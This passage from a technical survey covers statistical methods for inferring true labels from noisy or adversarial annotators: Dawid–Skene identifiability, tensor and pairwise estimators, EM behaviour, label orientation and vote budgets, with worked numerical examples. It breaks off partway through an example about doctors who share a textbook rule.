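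Allman and colleagues get around this by grouping annotators and treating each combination of votes as a single answer. A pair of yes-or-no annotators has four possible answers, so five such annotators, in groups of two, two and one, act like three annotators with four, four and two possible answers. For three classes, the Kruskal ranks are then typically 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the required 8.

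"Typically" is needed because the parameters are only generically identifiable, which means there are rare exceptions. In general, 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 yes-or-no annotators are enough for K classes, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. That is 5 annotators for three or four classes, 7 for eight and 21 for a thousand. Counting unknowns shows that a thousand classes need at least 14, so the requirement cannot be much lower. Goodman's three-class example has one variable fewer than this rule requires. Its 14 parameters generate distributions that fill only 13 dimensions, so the parameters can always change in some direction without changing the distribution of votes.

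The same grouping works for rules that only narrow down the possible classes. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) gives conditions under which such rules form three groups, two with full Kruskal rank and one with Kruskal rank at least 2.

Allman and colleagues consider the exceptions too rare to matter in most data analysis, but real annotators' confusion matrices are not drawn at random. The annotators may all have learned from the same manual, and if it fails to distinguish two classes, their matrices will be among the exceptions.

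### When pairwise tables are enough

Third moments are hard to estimate because three annotators have to label the same items, and their votes are spread over K³ cells. Ibrahim and colleagues (2019) show that pairwise tables are enough if every class has a *specialist*, an annotator who almost never chooses that class unless it is correct.

Suppose a specialist answers 3 only when the truth is 3. Another annotator's answers on the items the specialist labels 3 then directly give column 3 of the other annotator's confusion matrix. The specialist can still miss plenty of class 3 items. One well-trained annotator could be the specialist for every class.

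We can identify the specialists from the pairwise tables without knowing in advance who they are. To estimate A_1, we take each answer given by each other annotator and compute the distribution of annotator 1's votes on the items that received that answer. Each distribution is an average of the columns of A_1, weighted by the share of each true class among those items. With three classes, the distributions all lie in a triangle whose corners are the columns of A_1, and the distributions for the specialists' answers are at the corners. The *successive projection algorithm* finds the corners by picking the distribution farthest from the origin, removing that direction from all the others, and repeating until it has K corners.

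This works because the class shares can't be negative, so nothing lies outside the triangle. The same constraint rules out the rotations. A specialist's trusted answer has a positive probability in only one class, and its probabilities stay non-negative after rotation only if the corresponding row of Q has no negative entries. If every class has a specialist, Q can't have any negative entries, and a rotation matrix without negative entries can only reorder the classes.

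Without specialists, the algorithm still returns an answer. In the earlier example, on the items that annotator 2 labels 1, annotator 1 gives the three answers 66%, 17% and 17% of the time. If these are the only two annotators, the algorithm treats this distribution as a corner, which amounts to assuming that annotator 2 is perfect. It therefore estimates that annotator 1 is right 66% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

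Ibrahim and colleagues prove that near-specialists are enough, though the error grows with how often they mislabel other classes. They also show that a large enough random panel will contain near-specialists by chance, but their bound on its size grows exponentially with the number of classes, so training a specialist is a better plan. A second result replaces the specialists with a weaker condition, that the annotators' answer probabilities be *sufficiently scattered*, or spread widely enough to rule out a rotation. Two separate groups of annotators must both meet this condition.

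Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, need only one such group. Their method uses the table of every annotator paired with every other, including the table R_11 that annotator 1 would produce by labelling everything twice with independent errors. Nobody can observe R_11, but two other annotators allow them to calculate it:

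R_11 = R_12 R_32⁻¹ R_31

This is the triplet formula a_1² = m_12 m_13 / m_23 with matrices in place of numbers.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared the methods on several datasets labelled by trained classifiers. On the four-class Nursery dataset, when each classifier labelled a random half of the items, the pairwise successive projection method got 4.5% of the labels wrong and Zhang and colleagues' tensor method got 37.2% wrong. When every classifier labelled every item, the error rates were 2.8% and 3.1%. This fits the claim that third moments need more data. The majority vote did almost as well as the pairwise method, with error rates of 4.8% when classifiers labelled half the items and 2.9% when they labelled all of them. The pairwise method had a much larger advantage over the majority vote on a five-class dataset of web search ratings by online workers, where it got 15.2% wrong and the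 majority vote got 26.9% wrong.

### How many noisy labels does an item need?

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they train a classifier on unreliable labels. They describe the errors with a *noise transition matrix*, which is a confusion matrix for the labelling process as a whole. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, allow this matrix to differ from item to item, since a blurred photograph leads to different errors from a sharp one. They prove that if the matrix for a given item is invertible, three independent labels from the same process are necessary and sufficient to determine it. Sufficiency follows from Kruskal's theorem, because all three labels have Kruskal rank K.

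An example with two classes shows that two labels per item are not enough. In one version, an item is positive with probability 0.7, and labels are wrong for 20% of positives and 20% of negatives. In the other, an item is positive with probability 0.8, and labels are wrong for 24.2% of positives and 7% of negatives. In both versions, two labels are both positive about 46% of the time and both negative about 22% of the time. A third label distinguishes the versions, because all three labels are positive 36.1% of the time in the first and 34.8% in the second.

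Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, require 2K − 1 labels per item, which for 1,000 classes means 1,999 labels instead of three. The two results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues do not assume an invertible matrix. For example, annotators might call positive reviews positive 90% of the time, negative reviews positive 10% of the time, and mixed reviews positive half the time, and never answer "mixed". The column for mixed reviews is then the average of the other two, so the Kruskal rank is 2 instead of 3. If each of M labels has a Kruskal rank of 2, the general condition becomes 2M ≥ 2K + M − 1, or M ≥ 2K − 1, so three classes need five labels.

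Most training sets have fewer than three labels per item, and three votes on one photograph are too few to estimate a probability distribution, so researchers have to pool similar items. Liu and colleagues discuss borrowing labels from an item's two nearest neighbours, which requires all three items to have the same true class and the same transition matrix. They cite earlier work in which more than 99% of items shared a class with both neighbours when the software measuring similarity was trained on clean labels, compared with around 80% when it was trained on noisy labels.

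They also prove that one noisy label is enough if the item has at least K features that are independent given the true class and each distinguish every pair of classes. The features then substitute for additional annotators. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with 30% of the labels wrong, the average error in the entries of the estimated matrix fell from 0.145 to 0.037 when they switched from ordinary features to ones designed to vary separately. Independence may not have caused the improvement, because the ordinary features came from a network trained on noisy labels and the others from one trained without labels.

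When one image carries several yes-or-no tags, the other tags can play the same role. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that two tags are enough to identify the error rates of a third if the two are independent given the third's true value. Many tags would fail this condition. For example, "boat" and "water" tend to appear together whether or not the picture contains a fish.

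### When the methods fail

Suppose no annotator distinguishes class 2 from class 3, so the two classes have identical columns in every confusion matrix. The votes then determine only the two classes' combined share of the items, and any split of that share fits the votes equally well, as Allman and colleagues note. Adding more annotators who don't distinguish the two classes doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that, for each pair of classes, some annotators can tell the two apart.

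Diagonalisation, whitening and the pairwise methods also fail if the confusion matrices they invert are singular, and they become unreliable well before that point. If the two annotators in the three-class example were right 40% of the time instead of 80%, the expected counts in their joint table would be 340 on the diagonal and 330 elsewhere. Random variation moves each count by about 17, so 3,000 items would provide very little information. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) bounds the error after whitening by a term that divides the tensor's sampling error by σ^1.5. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the second moment, which is close to zero when that matrix is nearly singular. Lowering accuracy from 80% to 40% makes σ 49 times smaller and this term 343 times larger.

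These results all assume that the number of classes, K, is known. Choosing K too large creates the same ambiguity as two identical classes, because the model can split one real class in two in any proportion. Choosing K too small can give a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly. Suppose 80% of people are healthy, 10% are mildly ill and 10% are severely ill, and three tests are independent within each of these groups. Each test is positive for 5% of the healthy, 50% of the mildly ill and 95% of the severely ill. A model with two classes, ill and healthy, reproduces the frequency of every combination of results exactly, but it estimates the prevalence at 15.4% instead of 20%, and the tests' sensitivity at 86% instead of 72.5%.

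## How is it decided which recovered class means "true"?

The methods described so far recover the hidden classes without their names. Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and 30% of the items are positive. The share of items on which all three vote positive is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1554

Now reverse every true label, so that 70% of the items are positive and the annotators are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The share becomes

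0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1554

These are the same two terms in the opposite order, and the same is true of the other seven combinations of votes. Even unlimited data therefore leaves two solutions, which give every item opposite labels.

In the full model, the mirror image replaces each annotator's sensitivity with one minus their specificity, and their specificity with one minus their sensitivity. For the chest X-rays, it implies that 94.6% of the asbestos workers have thickened pleura and that reader 1 detects only 1.1% of them. We can reject this because the condition is uncommon and radiologists can read X-rays, but both reasons come from outside the votes.

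Knowing which class is rarer is enough to choose between the two solutions. When all the skills change sign, the third moment that Jaffe and colleagues use stays the same only if b, the average true label, changes sign too, so the sign of b determines the signs of the skills. This doesn't help when the classes are equally common, because b is then zero. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, meet the same ambiguity when they choose a starting point for expectation–maximization. They estimate the share of positive items from a quadratic equation whose two roots add up to 1. One root leads the algorithm towards the true labels and the other towards their opposites.

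With K classes there are K! ways to assign the names, which is 6 for three classes and 3,628,800 for ten. Agreement alone generally can't determine which assignment is right, but it can under the one-coin model with three or more classes. That model assumes all wrong answers are equally likely, so the correct answer in each recovered class is the one whose probability differs from the rest. But a panel that consistently called cats dogs, dogs foxes and foxes cats would produce the same pattern.

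### Versions of the better-than-chance assumption

Researchers usually choose between the solutions by assuming some competence among the workers. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2015) lists three common versions of this assumption for the binary one-coin model. An accuracy of at least 1/2 is assumed for every worker, for the average worker, or for one particular worker. *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) in effect uses the third, because it chooses the sign of its eigenvector to make the first user's entry non-negative. The table includes two more versions.

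| Assumption | Used by |
|---|---|
| Every annotator is better than chance | Shah and Zhou |
| In each of three groups, the correct answer is on average the most likely one, for every class | Zhang and colleagues (full model) |
| The average skill is positive | Bonald and Combes; Gao and Zhou; Zhang and colleagues (one-coin model) |
| More than half of the annotators are better than chance | Jaffe and colleagues |
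| One named annotator is better than chance | Ghosh and colleagues; Dalvi and colleagues |

For binary one-coin annotators, the first assumption is the strongest and implies all the others. The group condition implies a positive average skill. A positive average skill and a competent majority don't imply each other, and they can lead to opposite labels. Suppose the votes fit accuracies of either 60%, 60% and 10%, or 40%, 40% and 90%. Someone who assumes that most annotators are competent picks the first set, while someone who assumes a positive average skill picks the second.

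Trusting one annotator assumes the least about the panel, but the researcher has to know which annotator to trust. Knowing only that somebody on the panel is good doesn't help, because a panel with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 30% has good members, and so does its mirror image, with 10%, 20% and 70%. Ghosh and colleagues compare the recovered labels with the trusted annotator's votes and reverse the labels if the two mostly disagree. With enough votes, an annotator who is right only 55% of the time is sufficient. With 100 votes, this annotator would lead to the wrong decision about whether to reverse the labels about 13% of the time, even if the recovered labels were otherwise perfect.

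The votes can test these assumptions only in part. Under conditional independence, two annotators' votes covary positively if their skills have the same sign and negatively if the signs differ. The votes therefore sort everyone except the guessers into two camps. If both camps have members, somebody must be worse than chance. If there is only one camp, its members could all be good or all be bad. Because the votes can't show which camp is better than chance, the researcher has to assume it. Assuming a competent majority selects the larger camp, and assuming a positive average selects the camp with more total skill.

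In practice, assuming that annotators are better than chance mostly means assuming that they understand the question as the researcher does. This is easy to accept for doctors or for a medical test designed to detect a disease, but harder for a feature inside a neural network, which has no built-in "yes" direction. The assumption also doesn't rule out errors that competent annotators share.

Average accuracy can be an unreliable guide. By Gao and Zhou's theorem, 100 annotators labeling a million items need an average accuracy of only about 50.1% to determine which class means "true". But Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the total skill, so half the skill requires four times as many items. Their difficult case has two opposing pairs of annotators and a crowd of near-guessers. If one pair is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, swapping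 these accuracies changes neither the total skill nor any correlation among the four. The two possibilities can be distinguished only by which pair the near-guessers agree with slightly more often.

Zhang and colleagues' group condition can fail even when annotators are quite informative. Suppose annotators call mixed reviews positive 50% of the time, negative 40% and mixed 10%. "Positive" is then the most likely answer for both mixed and positive reviews, so the algorithm has two candidates for the positive class and picks between them at random.

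The orientation can also differ between parts of a dataset. Dalvi and colleagues imagine two groups of users who rate separate sets of items. One group is always right, the other is always wrong, and the only user who rates both sets is guessing. The labels in each set can then be flipped independently. Trusting a user in one group doesn't help orient the other group's set, and a positive average may not determine the orientation either.

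### Guessers and annotators who are reliably wrong

An annotator who is right 10% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, once the researcher knows to reverse the votes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore measure competence by squared skill, which is 0.64 for both. Gao and Zhou's bound on labelling errors also depends only on how far each accuracy is from 1/2, in either direction, if one can reverse all the labels at the end.

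Suppose half of a panel is right 80% of the time and the other half 20%. We can use the votes to separate the two halves and sort the items into two classes almost perfectly if the panel is large. But the average skill is zero and neither half is a majority, so we can't use either assumption to decide which half to believe. If the bad half guessed at random instead, the votes would contain less information, but we could tell which class means "true".

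Guessers complicate the computation. Shah and Zhou prove that an objective function cannot be convex if it gives no weight to the answers of zero-skill workers and rates workers as more able when they match the inferred answer. An algorithm that improves its estimates step by step may therefore stop at a solution that is not the best.

### How many adversaries can a panel tolerate?

Someone who reverses a fixed share of their answers at random is easy to handle, because the one-coin model still applies. Adversaries can do more damage by choosing which items to get wrong and coordinating their answers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) studies a panel of n workers in which at least n/2 + 2 follow the binary one-coin model and are better than chance, so a panel of 100 can include up to 48 adversaries. The adversaries can collude and make different errors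 on different items, but they can't react to the honest workers' answers.

Their theorem states that exact agreement rates for every pair of workers are then consistent with only one set of error rates. Let c_ij be the covariance, across items, between the error probabilities of workers i and j. In terms of skills, the average product of their votes is

m_ij = a_i a_j + 4c_ij

An honest worker's error probability is the same on every item, so it has zero covariance with any other worker's error probability. Suppose two solutions fit the agreement rates, each with at least n/2 + 2 honest workers. The two sets of honest workers must share at least four members. The triplet formula applies to any three of these shared workers, and since they are better than chance in both solutions, their skills must be the same in both. Comparing each remaining worker with one of the shared workers then determines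 the remaining skills.

If only half the workers are honest, agreement rates are not enough to identify them. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct agreement rates that fit two different explanations, in both of which every worker is right more than half the time. In one, the first half of the panel is accurate and honest, while the second half is less accurate and makes correlated errors. In the other, the roles are reversed. Their guarantee for real data is also weak, because the bound on the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving the bound therefore takes about 256 times as many items.

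That guarantee also requires most workers to label most items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) removes this requirement. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates each worker's skill by comparison with the workers who labelled some of the same items, and discards the F highest and F lowest results. Ma and Olshevsky prove that when no worker shares items with more than F adversaries, the algorithm recovers the honest workers' skills if and only if the network of workers linked by shared items is *(2F + 1)-robust*. This means that for any two separate groups in the network, at least one has a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside its group, so a few adversaries in a poorly connected network can do more harm than many in a dense one.

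Votes alone are not enough once honest raters are in the minority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes adversaries who behave exactly like the honest raters, except that they first shuffle the items. Both groups agree internally equally well, so telling which group is honest requires outside information. If a fraction α of the raters are honest, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large (five if α is one fifth), and a researcher can check each group against a few of their own ratings.

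The number of personal ratings needed does not grow with the size of the dataset. The raters' workload is a bigger obstacle, since the bound on how many ratings each must provide grows as 1/α³, where α is the fraction of raters who are honest. If that fraction falls from a half to a tenth, the bound increases by a factor of 125.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) extends the search for honest annotators to the full Dawid–Skene model. It assumes more than K² honest annotators, whose agreement rates follow a simpler pattern than those of arbitrary adversaries. With three classes, ten honest annotators out of 100 could in principle be enough. But after splitting the annotators into two groups, the method still needs either one trusted annotator or an honest majority to tell which group is honest.

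### A few trusted labels

A researcher can also settle the orientation by finding out the true labels of a few items. Suppose the conditional-independence model holds and the recovered labelling is 80% accurate when it is the right way round. An expert labels five items chosen at random, and the researcher reverses the labelling if it disagrees with the expert on three or more. This picks the wrong orientation if at least three of the five items are among the labelling's errors, which has probability

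10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

One label would give a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, eleven would give 1.2% and twenty-one about 0.1%. With five labels, the chance falls from 32% if the labelling is 60% accurate to 0.1% if it is 95% accurate. If the expert is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the panel, the 5.8% rises to 11%.

Choosing carefully which items to label can reduce the number of labels needed. If the classes are equally common and the three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their unanimous votes are right 98.8% of the time. A single correct label on a unanimous item therefore gives the wrong orientation 1.2% of the time, which is as good as eleven labels on random items in the previous example.

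With K classes, the researcher has to name K − 1 of them, and the last class gets the remaining name. Labeling a random sample of items can easily miss a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of the items, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of it. Labeling the items that the model assigns most confidently to each recovered class is more efficient. For ten classes, nine such labels could be enough to choose among the 3,628,800 possible assignments of names.

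## How accurately can labels be recovered from a limited number of votes?

The identifiability results assume that we know the exact frequency of every combination of votes, but real datasets have a limited number of items and often only a few votes on each. Researchers usually fit the model to such data with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, as Dawid and Skene did.

### EM on ten items

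Suppose annotators A, B and C answer a yes-or-no question about ten items:

| Items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4–5 | no | no | no |
| 6–7 | yes | no | yes |
| 8–9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | no |

This example assumes the one-coin model and equally common classes to keep the arithmetic short. EM starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. A disagrees with the majority only on item 10, so A's estimated accuracy is 90%. B and C each disagree twice, so their estimated accuracy is 80%.

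The algorithm then uses these accuracies to reweight the votes. On item 10, A's vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the other two votes multiply the odds of "no" by 4 × 4 = 16. "No" is still ahead, but A now has a 36% chance of being right. When the algorithm re-estimates the accuracies, it credits A with 0.36 of a correct answer on item 10, and B and C with 0.64 each. It treats the other items in the same way and repeats the two steps:

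| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right on item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 76.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 74.9% | 49% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 74.4% | 52% |
| Final | 94.7% | 72.4% | 72% |

In the fourth round, the answer to item 10 changes from "no" to "yes". B and C each agree with A on seven items but with each other on only six, which suggests that A is the most accurate of the three. The final accuracies match those from the triplet formula. In the full Dawid–Skene model, EM also estimates the prior and counts each annotator's answers separately for each true class.

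### How a bad start misleads EM

EM never makes the observed votes less probable under the model from one round to the next, but it can still stop at a poor solution. If we start by treating C's votes as the truth, the estimated accuracies are 100% for C, 70% for A and 60% for B. An annotator with 100% accuracy has infinite weight, so every later round returns C's votes again. The observed votes are about half as probable under this solution as under the previous one. With 100 items in the same proportions, they would be about 560 times less probable.

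Gao and Zhou keep every estimated accuracy slightly away from 0 and 1. This prevents the algorithm from getting stuck completely, but the algorithm can still be slow. If we start 99% sure of C's votes, C's estimated error rate grows by only about a tenth per round, so we might easily stop too early.

Ibrahim and colleagues saw much worse failures in their 2019 experiments with trained classifiers. When each classifier labelled only half the items, EM got 66.5% of the Nursery labels wrong if it started from the majority vote, but only 4.4% if it started from their pairwise estimates. The majority vote itself got 4.8% wrong. On the two-class Adult dataset, EM raised the majority vote's error rate from 16% to 75%, and on Mushroom from 0.6% to 48%. Giving every item the same label would produce error rates close to these, so EM had probably merged the classes. When every classifier labelled every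 item, the majority vote was a good starting point on all three datasets.

### Starting from a tensor estimate

Zhang and colleagues start EM from confusion matrices estimated by tensor decomposition. Their guarantee depends on how much the annotators' answers differ between classes. If an annotator gives answers with probabilities P for one class and Q for another, the difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q). They multiply each annotator's divergence by the share of items that annotator labels, then average over the annotators. D denotes this average for the pair of classes that is hardest to tell apart.

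Zhang and colleagues prove that a single round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability if the initial confusion matrices are accurate enough and the number of annotators exceeds 1/D by a logarithmic factor. They also prove that with 1/(4D) annotators or fewer, any method can get a constant fraction of the items wrong. For annotators who label every item and are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no task, D is about 0.02, so 12 annotators are too few for any method to rule out such errors.

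The guarantee needs an enormous number of items because the bound for the tensor estimate grows as K⁵/σ¹³, where σ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the joint tables for pairs of annotator groups. With two equally common classes and groups that are right 70% of the time on average, σ is at most 0.08, so 1/σ¹³ is at least 10¹⁴. No real dataset is that large, so the theorem can't explain why the method works in practice. The one-coin version is less demanding because it starts from the triplet formula. For binary labels, Bonald and Combes show that estimating accuracies with the best possible error rate doesn't require EM.

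The tensor start made little difference to accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. They simulated 100 workers who each labelled about a fifth of 1,000 items. EM mislabelled 7.64% of the items from the tensor start and 7.65% from the majority vote, compared with 18.85% for the majority vote alone. EM did need fewer rounds from the tensor start. On five real datasets, the error rates from the two starts were within about one percentage point of each other. A tensor start can also be bad, as it was on the half-labelled Nursery data.

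### How the error falls as the panel grows

Gao and Zhou proved the first error rate for EM on the binary one-coin model. With M annotators, the share of wrong labels is at most

exp(−½ · max(Σ_i a_i², M · (2μ − 1) · log(μ/(1 − μ))))

where μ is the average accuracy after reversing the votes of anyone who is worse than chance. (Their version also caps accuracies just below 1.) Doubling a panel without changing its mix of skills therefore squares the bound, for example from 10% to 1%.

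The sum of squared skills is the larger term when a few experts work among many guessers. An annotator who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.64 to this sum, as much as sixteen annotators who are right 60% of the time combined. The other term is larger when everyone is similarly accurate.

Gao and Zhou show that no method can do substantially better on the hardest panels, so both terms are necessary up to constant factors. Their guarantee requires one class to be more common than the other, and the number of items to exceed M² times the logarithm of the number of items. For M = 100 annotators, this means more than about 117,000 items.

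Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, found the exact rate. In the one-coin model, the lowest achievable error rate on a large panel is roughly

Π_i √(1 − a_i²)

so each annotator multiplies the error by √(1 − a_i²). This factor is 0.98 for someone who is right 60% of the time, 0.8 for someone at 80% and 0.6 for someone at 90%. Halving the error takes about 34 annotators at 60%, but only three at 80%.

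The formula describes how quickly the error falls as annotators are added, but it doesn't give the exact error for a small panel. By this formula, a 1% error rate requires 21 annotators who are each 80% accurate, when 13 are enough. Gao and colleagues also prove that this rate can be achieved without knowing the annotators' accuracies in advance. It is enough to start with good enough estimates and reweight the votes once, which may explain why EM often works well after very few rounds.

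### How many votes should a researcher buy?

Online workers are paid per answer, so researchers need to know how many votes each item requires. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) studies a crowd in which a fraction q of the workers are experts who are always right and the rest guess. The researcher doesn't know which workers are experts and assigns items at random.

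Even someone who could identify the experts would have to guess the answer to an item that no expert labelled. With ℓ votes per item, the error rate is therefore at least ½(1 − q)^ℓ. In a majority vote, each vote is right with probability (1 + q)/2. The number of votes per item needed for a 1% error rate is:

| Share of experts | If the experts are known | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 | about 55 |
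| 10% | 38 | about 540 |

The ideal number of votes grows as (1/q) · log(1/ε), where ε is the target error rate, while majority voting needs a number that grows as 1/q². Karger and colleagues achieve the better rate without knowing who the experts are. Their algorithm repeatedly scores workers by how well they match the current answers, and scores answers by the workers who support them. When it scores a worker on an item, it leaves out that worker's own vote to avoid giving credit for self-agreement. The same results hold for workers of any skill if q is defined as the average squared skill and the average worker is better than chance.

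The guarantee is useful for its growth rate but too loose for planning a budget. It bounds the error by ε with (32/q) · log(2/ε) votes per item, which is 565 votes for a 1% error when 30% of workers are experts (q = 0.3). Majority voting needs only about 55 votes in the same setting. The guarantee requires fewer votes than majority voting only when fewer than about 3% of the workers are experts.

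Workers must also label enough items for their accuracy to be estimated. If each item gets ℓ votes and each worker labels r items, Karger and colleagues' algorithm beats majority voting only when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is greater than 1. They observed a similar threshold for EM. In a test with 28 online workers comparing colours, q was about 0.175 and the formula predicted an advantage from about five votes per item, but the advantage appeared at around eight.

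Karger and colleagues also prove that choosing assignments adaptively, for instance by buying extra votes on uncertain items, doesn't improve this growth rate in the worst case. They assume that workers are anonymous and don't return, so a researcher who can rehire proven experts could do much better.

### Results on three crowdsourced datasets

The 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues compares the methods on three yes-or-no tasks. In TREC, 762 workers judged 19,033 documents, with fewer than five votes on each. In Bluebird, 39 workers identified the bird species in 108 images. In RTE, 164 workers decided whether one piece of text follows from another, with ten votes on each of 800 items. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels:

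| Method | TREC | Bluebird | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.85 | 21.29 | 10.31 |
| Dawid–Skene EM | 30.02 | 12.03 | 7.25 |
| EM from a tensor start (Zhang and colleagues) | 29.58 | 12.03 | 7.12 |
| Dalvi and colleagues | 43.95 | 27.77 | 9.01 |
| Karger and colleagues | 51.95 | 11.11 | 39.75 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 43.03 | 27.77 | 49.12 |

EM beats the majority vote on all three datasets. The gain is largest on Bluebird, where every worker labelled every image, and much smaller on TREC relative to the number of errors. Starting EM from the tensor estimate hardly changes the result, and on TREC it increases the running time from 3 seconds to 15 minutes.

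Small differences on Bluebird mean little, since one image changes the error rate by 0.93 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report a majority-vote error of 24.07% on the same data, which is three more mislabelled images than the survey reports. Tie-breaking can't explain the difference, because all 39 workers labelled every image, so there were no ties.

The last three methods in the table all rely on the one-coin model, and two of them did far worse than majority vote on RTE. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real data violate the methods' idealized assumptions. On RTE, the main problem is probably how the items were distributed among the workers. Ghosh and colleagues' analysis assumes that every worker labels every item, but the average RTE worker labelled only 6% of them. Karger and colleagues assume that items are assigned at random and that every worker labels the same number.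 Dalvi and colleagues' method, which uses the same model but allows for missing votes, beat majority vote on RTE.

On Bluebird, Ghosh and colleagues' method and Dalvi and colleagues' method both did worse than majority vote, while the full Dawid–Skene model did much better. Missing votes can't explain these results, because every worker labelled every item. Workers may have recognised one species more reliably than the other, which the one-coin model doesn't allow.

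### When is the majority vote good enough?

Weighting can't help much when annotators are about equally skilled. With three votes on an item and equally common classes, weighting changes the answer only if one annotator outweighs the other two combined. If those two are each right 70% of the time, the third has to be right more than 84.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that in the one-coin model, the majority vote achieves the best possible error exponent only when all accuracies are equal.

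When one class is rare, the majority vote can be suboptimal even if all annotators are equally skilled. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) prove that, for an odd number of identical one-coin annotators who are better than chance, the majority vote is optimal exactly when the rarer class's share of the items is larger than the annotators' error rate. Suppose annotators are wrong 30% of the time and the rarer class makes up 20% of the items. A two-to-one vote for that class multiplies its odds by 7/3, too little to overcome prior odds of four to one against it. In a simulation of this case with three annotators, the majority vote was right 78.6% of the time and the optimal rule 84.1%.

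Purificato and colleagues also tested the methods on real data. On a balanced dataset with 20 votes per item, majority vote was right 94.2% of the time and no other method did better. On a product-matching dataset with only three votes per item, majority vote and a rule that gives every annotator the same average confusion matrix were both right 90.5% of the time, while EM, which estimates a separate matrix for each annotator, reached 94.0%.

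EM can be worth using even with few votes per item, as long as each annotator labels many items. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a 2026 simulation study, compares methods with three, five and seven votes per item. EM was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote when some annotators were adversarial, and three points more accurate when none were. A simpler rule, which weighted annotators by their agreement with the consensus, was no better than majority vote at three votes per item. Each annotator's own vote made up a third of that consensus, so even adversaries received nearly full weight.

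The majority vote can also be safer when the model is wrong. Gao and Zhou describe a panel in which half of the annotators are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other, while the other half have the opposite expertise. If one type of item is twice as common, EM gives most of the weight to the specialists in that type and little to the specialists in the rarer one. The majority vote weights both groups equally, and its error falls exponentially as the panel grows.

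Majority vote does badly when experts are rare. Gao and Zhou show that in a panel of M annotators, where experts are always right and everyone else guesses, it needs more than about √M experts to overcome the random votes. With 100 experts in a panel of 10,000, it gets about 16% of the items wrong.

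## Why do arbitrarily correlated sources leave the truth undetermined?

In the Dawid–Skene model, we can infer the annotators' accuracy from their votes because the model restricts how their errors can occur together. A short proof shows that if the errors can depend on each other in arbitrary ways, the votes provide no information about the true labels.

Let P(x) be the probability of each pattern of votes x = (x_1, …, x_M). Choose any rule q(y | x) that gives the probability of each true label y for items with that pattern, and define

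Pr(X = x, Y = y) = P(x) · q(y | x)

None of these numbers is negative, and summing them over y gives P(x), because q adds up to 1 over the possible labels for each pattern. They therefore form a valid joint distribution of votes and true labels, in which the votes have exactly the observed frequencies. We could have chosen any q, so every way of labelling the items is compatible with the votes. Adding items lets us estimate P more precisely, and adding annotators makes the patterns longer, but neither restricts q.

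Each row below applies a different rule to the chest X-ray data for the same 1,692 men. Every rule fits the counts of all eight vote patterns exactly, so the counts alone cannot determine which rule is correct.

| Men who have the condition | Prevalence | Cases reader 1 misses | Healthy men reader 1 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those reported by at least one reader | 10.6% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Those reported by at least two readers | 4.5% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
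| Those reported by reader 1 | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Those reported by nobody | 89.4% | 100% | 49.2% |

Walter and Irwig's fit assumes conditional independence, which leads to another choice of q, with a prevalence of 5.4% and a miss rate of 23.5% for reader 1. The last row is absurd, but the first is believable. If mild thickening is hard to see, the three readers could each miss between 35% and 53% of the cases without ever raising a false alarm.

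### A shared belief that passes for the truth

A simple model can fit the votes perfectly and still be badly wrong, as the following case shows.

Suppose several doctors diagnose a disease that half of their patients have. They all learned the same diagnostic rule from a textbook, and the rule gives the right answer for 70% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones. Call the rule's answer B. Each doctor reports B 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, and these slips are independent.

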